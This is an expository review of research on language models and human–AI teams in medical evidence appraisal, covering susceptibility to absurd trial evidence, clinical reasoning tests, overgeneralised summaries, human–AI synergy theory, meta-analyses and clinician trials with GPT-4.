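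Two people rated meta-reviews of 104 papers on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced each one. The weighted system averaged 4.56 for recognising disagreement and 4.21 for resolving it, compared with 3.64 and 3.08 for the best of four earlier methods. In a separate comparison, giving all opinions equal weight made the output much less similar to human-written meta-reviews. Equal weights worked for Dawes because experts had already picked out the useful cues, but nobody had done that with the reviewers' opinions.

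The weights reflect how well a reviewer argues, which is only a rough guide to whether the reviewer is right. A detailed but mistaken criticism could outweigh a brief one that identifies a fatal flaw. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system may underweight minority opinions. A medical version would need to judge how a trial was run, as systematic reviewers do when they appraise risk of bias, because a badly run trial can have a well-written report.

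People also hide disagreement. Reviewers who reported only the fixed-effect average for the two-trial example would give the same false impression as the model's one-line summary. Good reviews avoid this by reporting each trial's result and a measure of heterogeneity. A hospital can require a program's output to include both, and checking that each result is there is easier than judging whether the prose is balanced.

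### False evidence taken at face value

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to absurd evidence. They took 203 questions from MedEvidence, with the accompanying trial reports, and replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word (such as "blirbex"), a real treatment for another condition, an everyday object, or a poison or illegal drug. For example, a model might read a trial in which patients did better on mustard gas and have to answer the usual question about the outcome, with "uncertain" as an option.

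The researchers tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and the largest version of Llama 3.1, on 809 of these altered questions. Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often, so they sometimes knew enough to doubt the treatment. With the reports, they answered much as they had when the treatment was real. A prompt telling them to question the plausibility of the evidence helped a little, but every model's rate of "uncertain" answers stayed less than 13 percentage points above its rate for real treatments. For the toxic substances, up to 80 per cent of responses gave no sign that anything was wrong.

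Some responses explained the absurdity away. When a SIM card appeared as a treatment, one model wrote that the term might refer to a flat, "possibly absorbable" material. To see how this happens, the researchers tracked how Qwen2.5-7B represented the word "toaster" as it recurred in a trial report. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of words to distinguish treatments from everyday objects. After about six mentions, it classified "toaster" firmly as a treatment. This did not happen when they inserted the word into random sentences from other trials, so the particular report seems to have overridden what the model had learned about toasters.

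Not all of these answers are mistakes. The questions were about what "these studies" showed, so a model that accurately reports a trial's result has answered them. With "blirbex", the model probably has no better option, because new drugs often have unfamiliar names. With the poisons and household objects, though, a useful answer would give the reported result and add that it can't be right, as any doctor would.

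Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one, a second model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence in advance. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and then received that answer along with the trial reports. Both remedies made the models more likely to mention the problem and slightly more likely to answer "uncertain", but they still tended to follow the evidence. A medically trained model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, was no more sensitive to the substitutions than the others.

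The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better with toasters and mustard gas. A fabricated trial of a plausible drug is a harder problem. It would resemble the "blirbex" cases, and a human reviewer who had only a well-written report would probably also accept it. The defence is to check outside the report whether the trial was registered in advance and whether the journal has retracted the paper. A program can do both automatically. Relying on the doctor to spot the error is riskier, because people often fail to notice that a machine's advice is wrong.

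### Overreaction to new information

Doctors also have to revise their judgement as facts arrive one by one. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's dizziness comes from low blood pressure, and then learns that the patient began taking blood pressure tablets last week. That makes the explanation more likely. Learning that the patient had an appendix operation as a child should not affect the doctor's judgement.

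Medical schools assess this skill with script concordance tests. Each question describes a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. Students judge how much the fact should raise or lower confidence in that diagnosis or treatment. Examiners compare each answer with those of an expert panel. The panel's most common answer usually earns full credit, and its less common answers earn partial credit.

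In a study published in 2025, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave ten language models 750 of these questions. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 per cent. GPT-4o scored 63.9 per cent, DeepSeek R1 55.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1 per cent. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

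The models chose extreme answers too often and often failed to recognise when a new fact was irrelevant. ICT&health's *Study* (2025), a news report on the research, adds that the models tended to find reasons why an irrelevant fact mattered, whereas experienced clinicians would quickly ignore it.

The PcMED Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step may make them less flexible about uncertain cases. The scores only partly support this. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5 per cent and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 63.6 per cent. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest on the larger test.

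Performance on these questions is also a poor guide to clinical reasoning in general. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) discusses a study in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on some other reasoning tasks. Inexperienced people score similarly, as the students' results show, so models share this weakness more with novices than with the specialists who would normally make the decision.

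The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including the public script concordance questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, but a model could easily rank high across 30 benchmarks and still do poorly on one of them.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on cases that revealed information in stages. Overall scores ranged from 64 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78 per cent for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and newer models generally did better. Medical Economics reports that the models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when they had complete information. Yet they failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80 per cent of the time. A doctor needs that list most at the start of a case, when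 several explanations are still possible.

GPT-5.5 handled a simpler kind of revision well in the study by Krishna and colleagues. One question began with evidence that vitamin D and calcium reduced falls among older people, then added a trial in which a large annual dose of vitamin D increased them. The model recognised the evidence as conflicting or mixed in every attempt, and did the same on two similar questions. In each case, though, the new result clearly mattered. Script concordance questions are harder because the model must also judge how much a fact matters, and some facts don't matter at all.

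### Conclusions broader than the studies allow

Suppose a trial report says a drug reduced strokes over two years among patients under 80 with healthy kidneys. A summary that says "the drug reduces strokes" leaves out the patients' age limit, their kidney health and the length of the trial. A check for factual errors may pass the summary because nothing in it contradicts the report. But a doctor who reads it might prescribe the drug to an 88-year-old with kidney disease.

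In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models as for people (odds ratio 4.85, interval 3.06 to 7.70). Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, so it isn't safe to assume that each release will fix the mistakes of the last. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much its wording varies at random.

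The doctor's 74-year-old patient was in neither trial, so the doctor can use the results only by assuming that they also apply to this patient. Reviewers who use GRADE make that assumption visible when they lower a rating for indirectness. A summary that leaves out the limits relies on the same assumption but doesn't show it to the doctor.

GPT-5.5 seems able to recognise such limits when the task draws attention to them. Krishna and colleagues gave it a claim about olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, as maintenance treatment after a patient's first chemotherapy. They then added a positive trial in patients whose cancer had returned. The model correctly left its judgement of the claim unchanged in all five attempts, and did equally well on two similar questions. However, it could also recognise that papers came from a single trial and still count them as independent, so it may leave out the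 limits when it writes its own summary.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) uses 1,200 clinical documents to test two abilities that should be examined on the same texts. The first is preserving a doctor's doubt about a diagnosis when a model summarises a note or rewrites it for a patient. The second is identifying and ranking expressions of doubt when asked.

Until such tests exist for trial results, a hospital could require the program to list each trial's patients, dose and length of follow-up in separate fields beside its conclusion. Models extract these details fairly reliably, and the doctor could see at once that the trial included no one over 80 and the patient is 88.

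## When a person and a machine together can be more accurate than either

A doctor who catches some of a program's mistakes may be more accurate with it than either would be alone. Whether this happens depends on the cases where they disagree. In the earlier example, the doctor gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right and the program gets 88. Suppose both are right about 74 patients and both are wrong about 6. If the doctor always accepts an answer they share, the results in these 80 cases are fixed. They disagree on the other 20, where the program is right 14 times and the doctor 6 times.

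The program alone would get 88 right. Each correct override by the doctor adds one to that total, and each mistaken override subtracts one. With five correct overrides and two mistaken ones, the pair gets 91 right. If the doctor caught all six of the program's mistakes but also overrode it in six cases where it was right, the pair would get 88 right, the same as the program alone.

### Human correction and algorithmic correction

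Campagner and colleagues built a general account of synergy from this kind of counting. Human correction holds when the machine is wrong in most of the cases where the final decision sides with the person against it. Algorithmic correction holds when the person is wrong in most of the cases where the final decision sides with the machine. Their first theorem applies if the final decision always follows the person and the machine when they agree. Synergy then occurs if and only if both conditions hold, because human correction makes the pair more accurate than the machine alone and algorithmic correction makes it more accurate than the person alone.

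A hospital that knows whether the person or the machine is more accurate needs to check only one condition for synergy. If the machine is more accurate, human correction is necessary and sufficient, because a pair that is more accurate than the machine is also more accurate than the person. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is necessary and sufficient for the same reason.

The theorem follows from counting alone, so it holds for any set of decisions and no experiment could refute it. A hospital can use it to decide what to count, but not to find out whether its doctors can tell a good override from a bad one. The theorem also treats every error as equally serious, so a pair could achieve synergy by preventing ten false alarms while causing nine missed strokes.

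People sometimes abandon an answer that the machine shares. The paper gives a more general condition for these cases, which is that any net loss from such changes must be smaller than both the net gain from siding with the person and the net gain from siding with the machine.

### Seven sets of clinical decisions

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven datasets from earlier studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. Each of the three answers could be right or wrong, which gives eight possible "reliance patterns". The table shows how often each occurred in two of the datasets.

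| Person's first answer | Machine's answer | Final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error kept | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error corrected | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Mistaken override | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Person rightly gave way | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Person wrongly gave way | 21 | 540 |
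| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Shared right answer abandoned | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer kept | 947 | 6,464 |

In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI system. Over 1,548 decisions, their first answers were right 76 per cent of the time and their final answers 77 per cent. The machine's answers were right 80 per cent of the time, so the radiologists improved slightly with its help but were still less accurate than the machine alone.

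The radiologists and the machine disagreed 507 times. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of those cases and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so their corrections added more errors than they removed. Always choosing whichever answer was right would have given an accuracy of about 95 per cent. The pair would have been slightly more accurate than the machine alone if the radiologists had accepted its answer in just 47 of the 238 cases where they were wrong.

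They seem to have had little sense of which disagreements they were right about. Their first answer was right in 44 per cent of all the disagreements and in 46 per cent of those where they kept it, so choosing at random when to keep it would have worked almost as well.

The endoscopists in the colorectal study, who judged video clips of lesions with help from a real AI tool, were much better at knowing when to keep their own answers. When they disagreed with the tool, their first answers were right 58 per cent of the time, but the first answers they kept were right 79 per cent of the time. Overall, the endoscopists alone were right 77 per cent of the time, the tool alone 73 per cent, and the endoscopists using the tool 80 per cent.

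Part of that gain came from cases where the endoscopists and the machine had initially agreed. The endoscopists changed their answer 418 times in such cases, and 245 of those changes were correct. The net benefit of 72 correct decisions was a fifth of their improvement over working alone. Some of it may have come just from looking at the clip again, and the counts can't separate that from the machine's contribution.

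The next table covers all seven datasets. The last three showed synergy.

| Task | AI system | Person alone | Machine alone | Final decision | Sided with person: right / wrong | Sided with machine: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
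| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In all four failures, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction was missing. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people become less willing to correct a machine when it is strong. Their own counts fit that explanation poorly, because these clinicians kept their first answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements, which means they overrode the machine too often. When the machine is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so a person has to be more selective about overriding it than these clinicians were.

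None of the seven studies was a controlled test of the theory. Five used simulated AI, and researchers chose where it would be wrong, so its mistakes may not resemble those of real software. The same clinicians and cases also recur throughout each dataset, so the counts are less precise than they look. Both studies with real AI found synergy, but one of them, the X-ray study, contributed only 288 decisions.

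Some gains may also be too small to matter. For ulcerative colitis, the final decisions were only about one and a half points more accurate than the clinicians alone. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the usual yes-or-no measure of synergy leaves out the size of the gain and the time and effort needed to achieve it. A hospital might reasonably decide that a gain this small does not justify asking every clinician to consider every case twice.

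### Error correlation

The number of disagreements depends partly on error correlation, the degree to which the person and the machine are wrong on the same cases. The correlation is 0 if one is no more or less likely to be wrong when the other is, and 1 if they are always wrong together. In the table, the doctor is again wrong about 20 patients in 100 and the program about 12, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

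| Both wrong | Only the doctor wrong | Only the program wrong | Error correlation | Right if the better answer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.74 | 88 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 0.28 | 94 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | −0.03 | 98 |
| 0 | 20 | 12 | −0.18 | 100 |

In the first row, the doctor is wrong every time the program is, so no method of choosing between their answers can be more accurate than the program alone. In the last row, they are never both wrong on the same case, so a perfect method of choosing would get every case right.

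A low correlation between the person's errors and the machine's leaves room for improvement but doesn't guarantee it. The clinical counts imply an error correlation of about 0.04 for the knee scans and 0.36 for the colorectal clips, yet only the endoscopists achieved synergy. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish the potential for synergy from the effect a pair achieves. The radiologists could have gained up to 14 points over the machine but were three points less accurate than it. The endoscopists could have gained ten points over working alone and gained about a third of that.

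Giving a person and a machine different information is one way to increase their potential to be more accurate together than either is alone. In an experiment on house prices, Hemmer and colleagues gave people a photograph of each house, while the AI model had only tabular data. People working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people and machines overlap when they classify images. The researchers blurred photographs with varying amounts of noise and had people and several image classifiers sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. For some images, all six human judges were confidently right and at most one of five classifiers was. For others, at least four classifiers were right and at most one person was.

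The researchers then estimated the correlation between different judges' underlying confidence, which is related to error correlation but not the same. It was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. This is a good reason to ask a machine for the second opinion if it is about as accurate as a colleague. But a person paired with a weak machine, the early image classifier AlexNet, did not always beat two people.

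These comparisons set a person paired with a machine against two people or two machines, so they do not directly test whether the pair is more accurate than either member alone. The classifiers also predate today's language models, which learn from human writing and may share more of people's mistakes.

A hospital choosing a system could use a formula for the highest correlation between a person's errors and a machine's at which the two together can still be more accurate than either alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim to have found one in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, but their explanation contradicts their formula. They write that more accurate partners need a lower correlation, and that nearly perfect partners need a correlation close to zero. For two partners with the same accuracy, a, their formula gives a limit of a² / (1 − a), which rises with accuracy. The limit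 is 0.5 for partners who are right half the time and 3.2 for partners who are right 80 per cent of the time, and the second limit rules nothing out because no correlation can exceed 1.

In a footnote, Guo and colleagues say that the formula is exact only for partners whose accuracy is close to chance, and a hospital would have little use for those. The formula is therefore not safe to use, but their data do suggest that pairs with less correlated errors gain more. Pairs below the limit gained 4.2 per cent on average. The others gained 0.3 per cent, which chance could explain.

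### Combining the two judgements

A person and a machine can also combine their probabilities instead of choosing one answer. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease before anyone examines them. The doctor then estimates the chance at 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3, and the program estimates it at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the two estimates can be combined under Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds. The result is 28 to 3, or about 90 per cent, which is higher than either estimate.

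If the doctor's estimate is based entirely on test results that the program has already weighed properly, the right answer is still 80 per cent. Multiplying the odds would count the same evidence twice. A reviewer makes the same mistake by treating three papers from one trial as three trials. Economists call this "correlation neglect".

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how much such mistakes reduce accuracy. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would, on average, do at least as well with the machine's advice as without it. The advice would help less as the overlap grew or as the person became more expert. In this framework, someone whose accuracy falls after getting a machine's advice must be giving it the wrong weight.

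Steyvers and colleagues' Bayesian model learns the weights for the person and the machine from images with known answers. It estimates how accurate each is, how well each one's confidence tracks its accuracy, and how strongly their judgements are correlated, then calculates the probability of each label for a new image. A hospital could do something similar only if it had records of past cases that included both judgements and the correct answer, and the doctor with two conflicting trials has no such records.

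A simpler method may be enough where such a file exists. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary regression that gives each answer more weight when the person or model giving it is more confident. In the test, people and language models had to tell the real version of a neuroscience abstract from one with altered results. The models were more accurate than the human experts, yet adding a person to any team of models improved the team's accuracy. The regression also did better than the Bayesian model.

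When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the answers, adding a person no longer reliably helped. With the noisy images, ignoring confidence made no difference to the human–machine teams. The models were versions of Llama 2, from 2023, and the researchers chose models and test questions that kept the gap between people and machines small. They acknowledge that people might have nothing to add to a far better machine.

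### Why no simple rule guarantees a gain

Giving a person and a machine fixed shares of every decision has a basic weakness, because each may be more accurate on different cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a doctor and an algorithm that grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. The patients come in two equally common types. For the first type, the doctor's average error is 1.15 and the algorithm's is 0.2, but for the second, the doctor's is 0.35 and the algorithm's is 0.8.

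If the doctor gives both judgements equal weight for every patient, the average error is 0.625, halfway between the algorithm's 0.5 and the doctor's 0.75. Any other fixed weight also gives an error between those two figures, so it can't beat the algorithm. If the doctor instead gives their own judgement a quarter of the weight for the first type and three quarters for the second, the error falls to 0.45. Reversing those weights raises it to 0.8, which is worse than either alone.

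Synergy is also possible when the doctor and algorithm struggle with the same type of patient. In another example, both do worse on the first type than on the second, but the doctor does very badly on the first and almost perfectly on the second. The same varying weights again reduce the error to 0.45. Synergy depends on each party being more accurate than the other for some type of patient, and on the doctor knowing roughly which. If one party is at least as good as the other for every type, synergy is impossible in this model.

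The algorithm's help also makes the doctor less accurate for the second type of patient, raising the average error from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, a combination with synergy can never improve on the person for every group. For every group to gain, the algorithm would have to be more accurate than the person for all of them, and then no combination could beat the algorithm alone.

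These results assume that, for each type of patient, the combined error lies between the two separate errors. That isn't always true of averaged numerical estimates. If the doctor puts a patient's risk at 10 per cent, the program puts it at 30 per cent and the true figure is 20 per cent, a simple average is exactly right. When errors often cancel in this way, combining the estimates with fixed weights can be more accurate than relying on either the doctor or the program alone.

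Following whichever party is more confident is not a reliable way to use the person and the machine where each is better. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this rule can fail even when both are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time.

Combining the judgements of a doctor and a program can be less accurate than using either alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, both give 45 a 90 per cent chance of disease, and all 45 have it. Both give another 45 a 30 per cent chance, and 15 have it. For five of the last ten, the doctor says 90 per cent and the program says 30 per cent, and for the other five the probabilities are reversed. None of the ten has the disease. The doctor and the program each get 80 diagnoses right. Following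 whichever is more confident, or averaging their probabilities, gets all ten disagreements wrong and 75 diagnoses right overall.

Peng and colleagues show that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will do worse than the less accurate party on some set of cases, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. No other rule is therefore guaranteed to work everywhere, but one that fails in one hospital may still work well in another. Campagner and colleagues go too far when they describe the result as showing that synergy is generally impossible for such rules.

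One way round this is for the parties to judge independently, which a hospital can't ensure when both rely on the same notes. The other is to learn from past cases how the two behave together. This requires recording the doctor's answer before the doctor sees the program's, along with the final decision and the eventual outcome. In the example, these records would show that patients on whom doctor and program disagree turn out to be healthy, and a rule based on that pattern would get 85 diagnoses right. Separate accuracy figures for the doctor and the program won't reveal the pattern.

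The theorem also has an exception for certainty. A calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent is always right, so the other can safely defer to it. A hospital could therefore let one party decide and have the other step in only to correct obvious errors. This is close to Meehl's advice about the professor with the broken leg, and it works only if people reserve certainty for decisive facts. Even 95 per cent confidence isn't enough for a guarantee, because that figure may be far too high when the other party disagrees.

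### When nobody knows how good the machine is

A record of past cases becomes less useful whenever the supplier updates the program or doctors use it for a new kind of question. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can still be sure of benefiting from the machine. In their model, the person knows how the machine's estimates compare with their own, which is easy to find out, but doesn't know exactly how accurate the machine's estimates are. They look for a way of using the machine that never does worse than the person alone, and sometimes does better, as long as the machine's quality falls within a plausible range. In the terms used so far, this would guarantee augmentation but not synergy.

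A person and a machine together can be more accurate than either alone if the machine's estimates follow the truth to at least some minimum extent and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. The person can then adjust their own estimate slightly towards whatever the machine adds to it.

If the errors are positively correlated, a gain can be guaranteed only when γ < δ × n. Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's and the machine's errors (how much they vary together), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the machine's estimates and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.1 when a quarter of the variation is noise, and below 0.2 when half of it is. A gain can therefore be guaranteed with more shared error when the person's estimates are noisier, which Byun and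 Wilder interpret as a step towards automation.

They then measured how closely the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in 2025, correlated with people's errors. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 when the task was to predict the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench is probably unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

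Changing the prompt rarely solved the problem. The researchers asked the models to correct likely human errors, to reason differently from people or to rely on different information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, when they asked for contrarian predictions about the social science experiments. Even then, the combined forecasts improved only slightly, because the people were much more accurate than the model.

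On ForecastBench, rescaling the people's forecasts to fit the outcomes as closely as possible cut their average squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Adding the model's forecasts with the standard prompt left the error at 0.154.

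## What trials found, and the argument for letting the machine decide alone

Hundreds of experiments have compared people who had help from AI with people who did not. Far fewer have also tested the AI alone, which a test of synergy requires. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 results on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

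On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Hedges' g measures each difference as the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), with a small correction for small samples. The combination scored below the better party (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) and above the person alone (g = +0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, it would score about two points below the better party and six points above the person.

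Results varied greatly between studies, with an I² of 97.7 per cent for the comparison with the better of person and machine, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or program. The type of task and the relative strength of person and machine explained some of the variation.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
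| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, gives summarising social media posts as an example of a creative task and diagnosing patients as an example of a decision. Drafting a summary of two conflicting trials with a program's help is closer to a creative task, but the doctor must then decide whether to prescribe, and results for one may not apply to the other.

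Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative strength with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks. People working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and people using the AI with 69 per cent. For photographs of birds, people working alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

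Another explanation is that people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. A person who ignored the machine completely would match the better party when the person was stronger, but fall well short of it when the machine was stronger. The loss of 0.54 is therefore good evidence against giving the weaker party the final decision, but weaker evidence against other ways of combining the two. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance, and they showed a small average gain with an interval too wide to be informative (g = 0.22, from −0.42 to 0.87).

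Publication bias may also have affected these results. In the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues report tests that found no sign of it for synergy but did for augmentation, where less precise results tended to show larger benefits. The benefit of 0.64 over people alone may therefore be too large. Publication bias is less likely to explain the loss against the better party, since researchers and journals would probably favour successful combinations. That loss may still be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers identified the better party from the same scores they used in the comparison. When person and machine were close, the higher score was sometimes due to chance.

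### Newer systems and better-informed users

Most of these experiments used systems older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which raised the possibility that the losses would disappear as AI improved.

The losses from combining people with AI have not disappeared so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers about generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 after the researchers removed eight outlying experiments. The earlier average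 of −0.23 and the new one of −0.35 come from different tasks and participants, so they don't show that the problem is getting worse.

This second analysis is itself a machine synthesis, in which AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a "sanity check". An agent built on a different company's model repeated some of the work. It made the same decision about whether to include a paper 90 per cent of the time when working from abstracts and 83 per cent when working from full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. As in the extraction tests described earlier, copying numbers seems to be the safer part. Misreading an experiment's design or missing eligible studies could do more damage, and a similar agent might make the same mistake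 when checking the work.

The newer analysis also found more synergy where person and machine divided the work, which supports the idea that the usual arrangement is part of the problem. But the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat the finding as a suggestion for future experiments.

People may also do badly with AI because experiments rarely give them a chance to learn when it is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback. The human–AI combination did somewhat better in those conditions,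 by 0.34, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The average was a gain of 0.30 over the better party with explanations and feedback, but a loss of 0.31 with explanations alone. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so it may help only people who have learned from experience when to believe it. These averages compare different studies, since no experiment in the set varied the feedback itself, and only 24 results came from conditions with both. Such feedback would be hard to provide in a hospital. A doctor who prescribes a stroke-prevention drug may wait years to learn what happened, and even then can't know whether the patient would have had a stroke without the drug.

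### Doctors using language models

The 2024 and 2026 averages include students and paid online participants as well as professionals. Trials with doctors are fewer, and the best known of these used OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works, and the rest had only the reference works. Other doctors then scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. They also scored the answers GPT-4 gave on its own.

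Goh, Gallo and colleagues used a similar design in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024) to study decisions about treatment and further tests. They recruited 92 doctors and wrote five cases, each with a scoring guide that five experts had agreed on. The table gives the results of both trials and of a later study in a Boston emergency department.

| Study | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
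|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Emergency diagnosis, o1-preview (exact or very close) | 55% and 50% | Not tested | 67% |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by an estimated two points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, but with only six cases the interval was wide, from 2 to 30. The scores were marks for a whole written answer, so a score of 92 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-4 would diagnose 92 per cent of patients correctly.

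The trial doesn't show why the doctors gained so little from a model that did so well alone. Poor prompting may be one reason. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 before the test, whereas the doctors wrote theirs as they went along, and nine of the 25 with access had used such a model at most once. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impression when GPT-4 suggested something better. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. Which one is right matters because a hospital could fix poor prompting with training or a ready-made prompt, but might have no easy cure for doctors who reject good advice. *From Tool to Teammate* addressed the problem in a later trial with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration.

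The management trial had a better result for the doctors. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it after statistical adjustment (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but the interval for that comparison runs from about nine points worse to seven points better. The trial shows that GPT-4 helped the doctors, but not whether they did better or worse with it than the model did alone.

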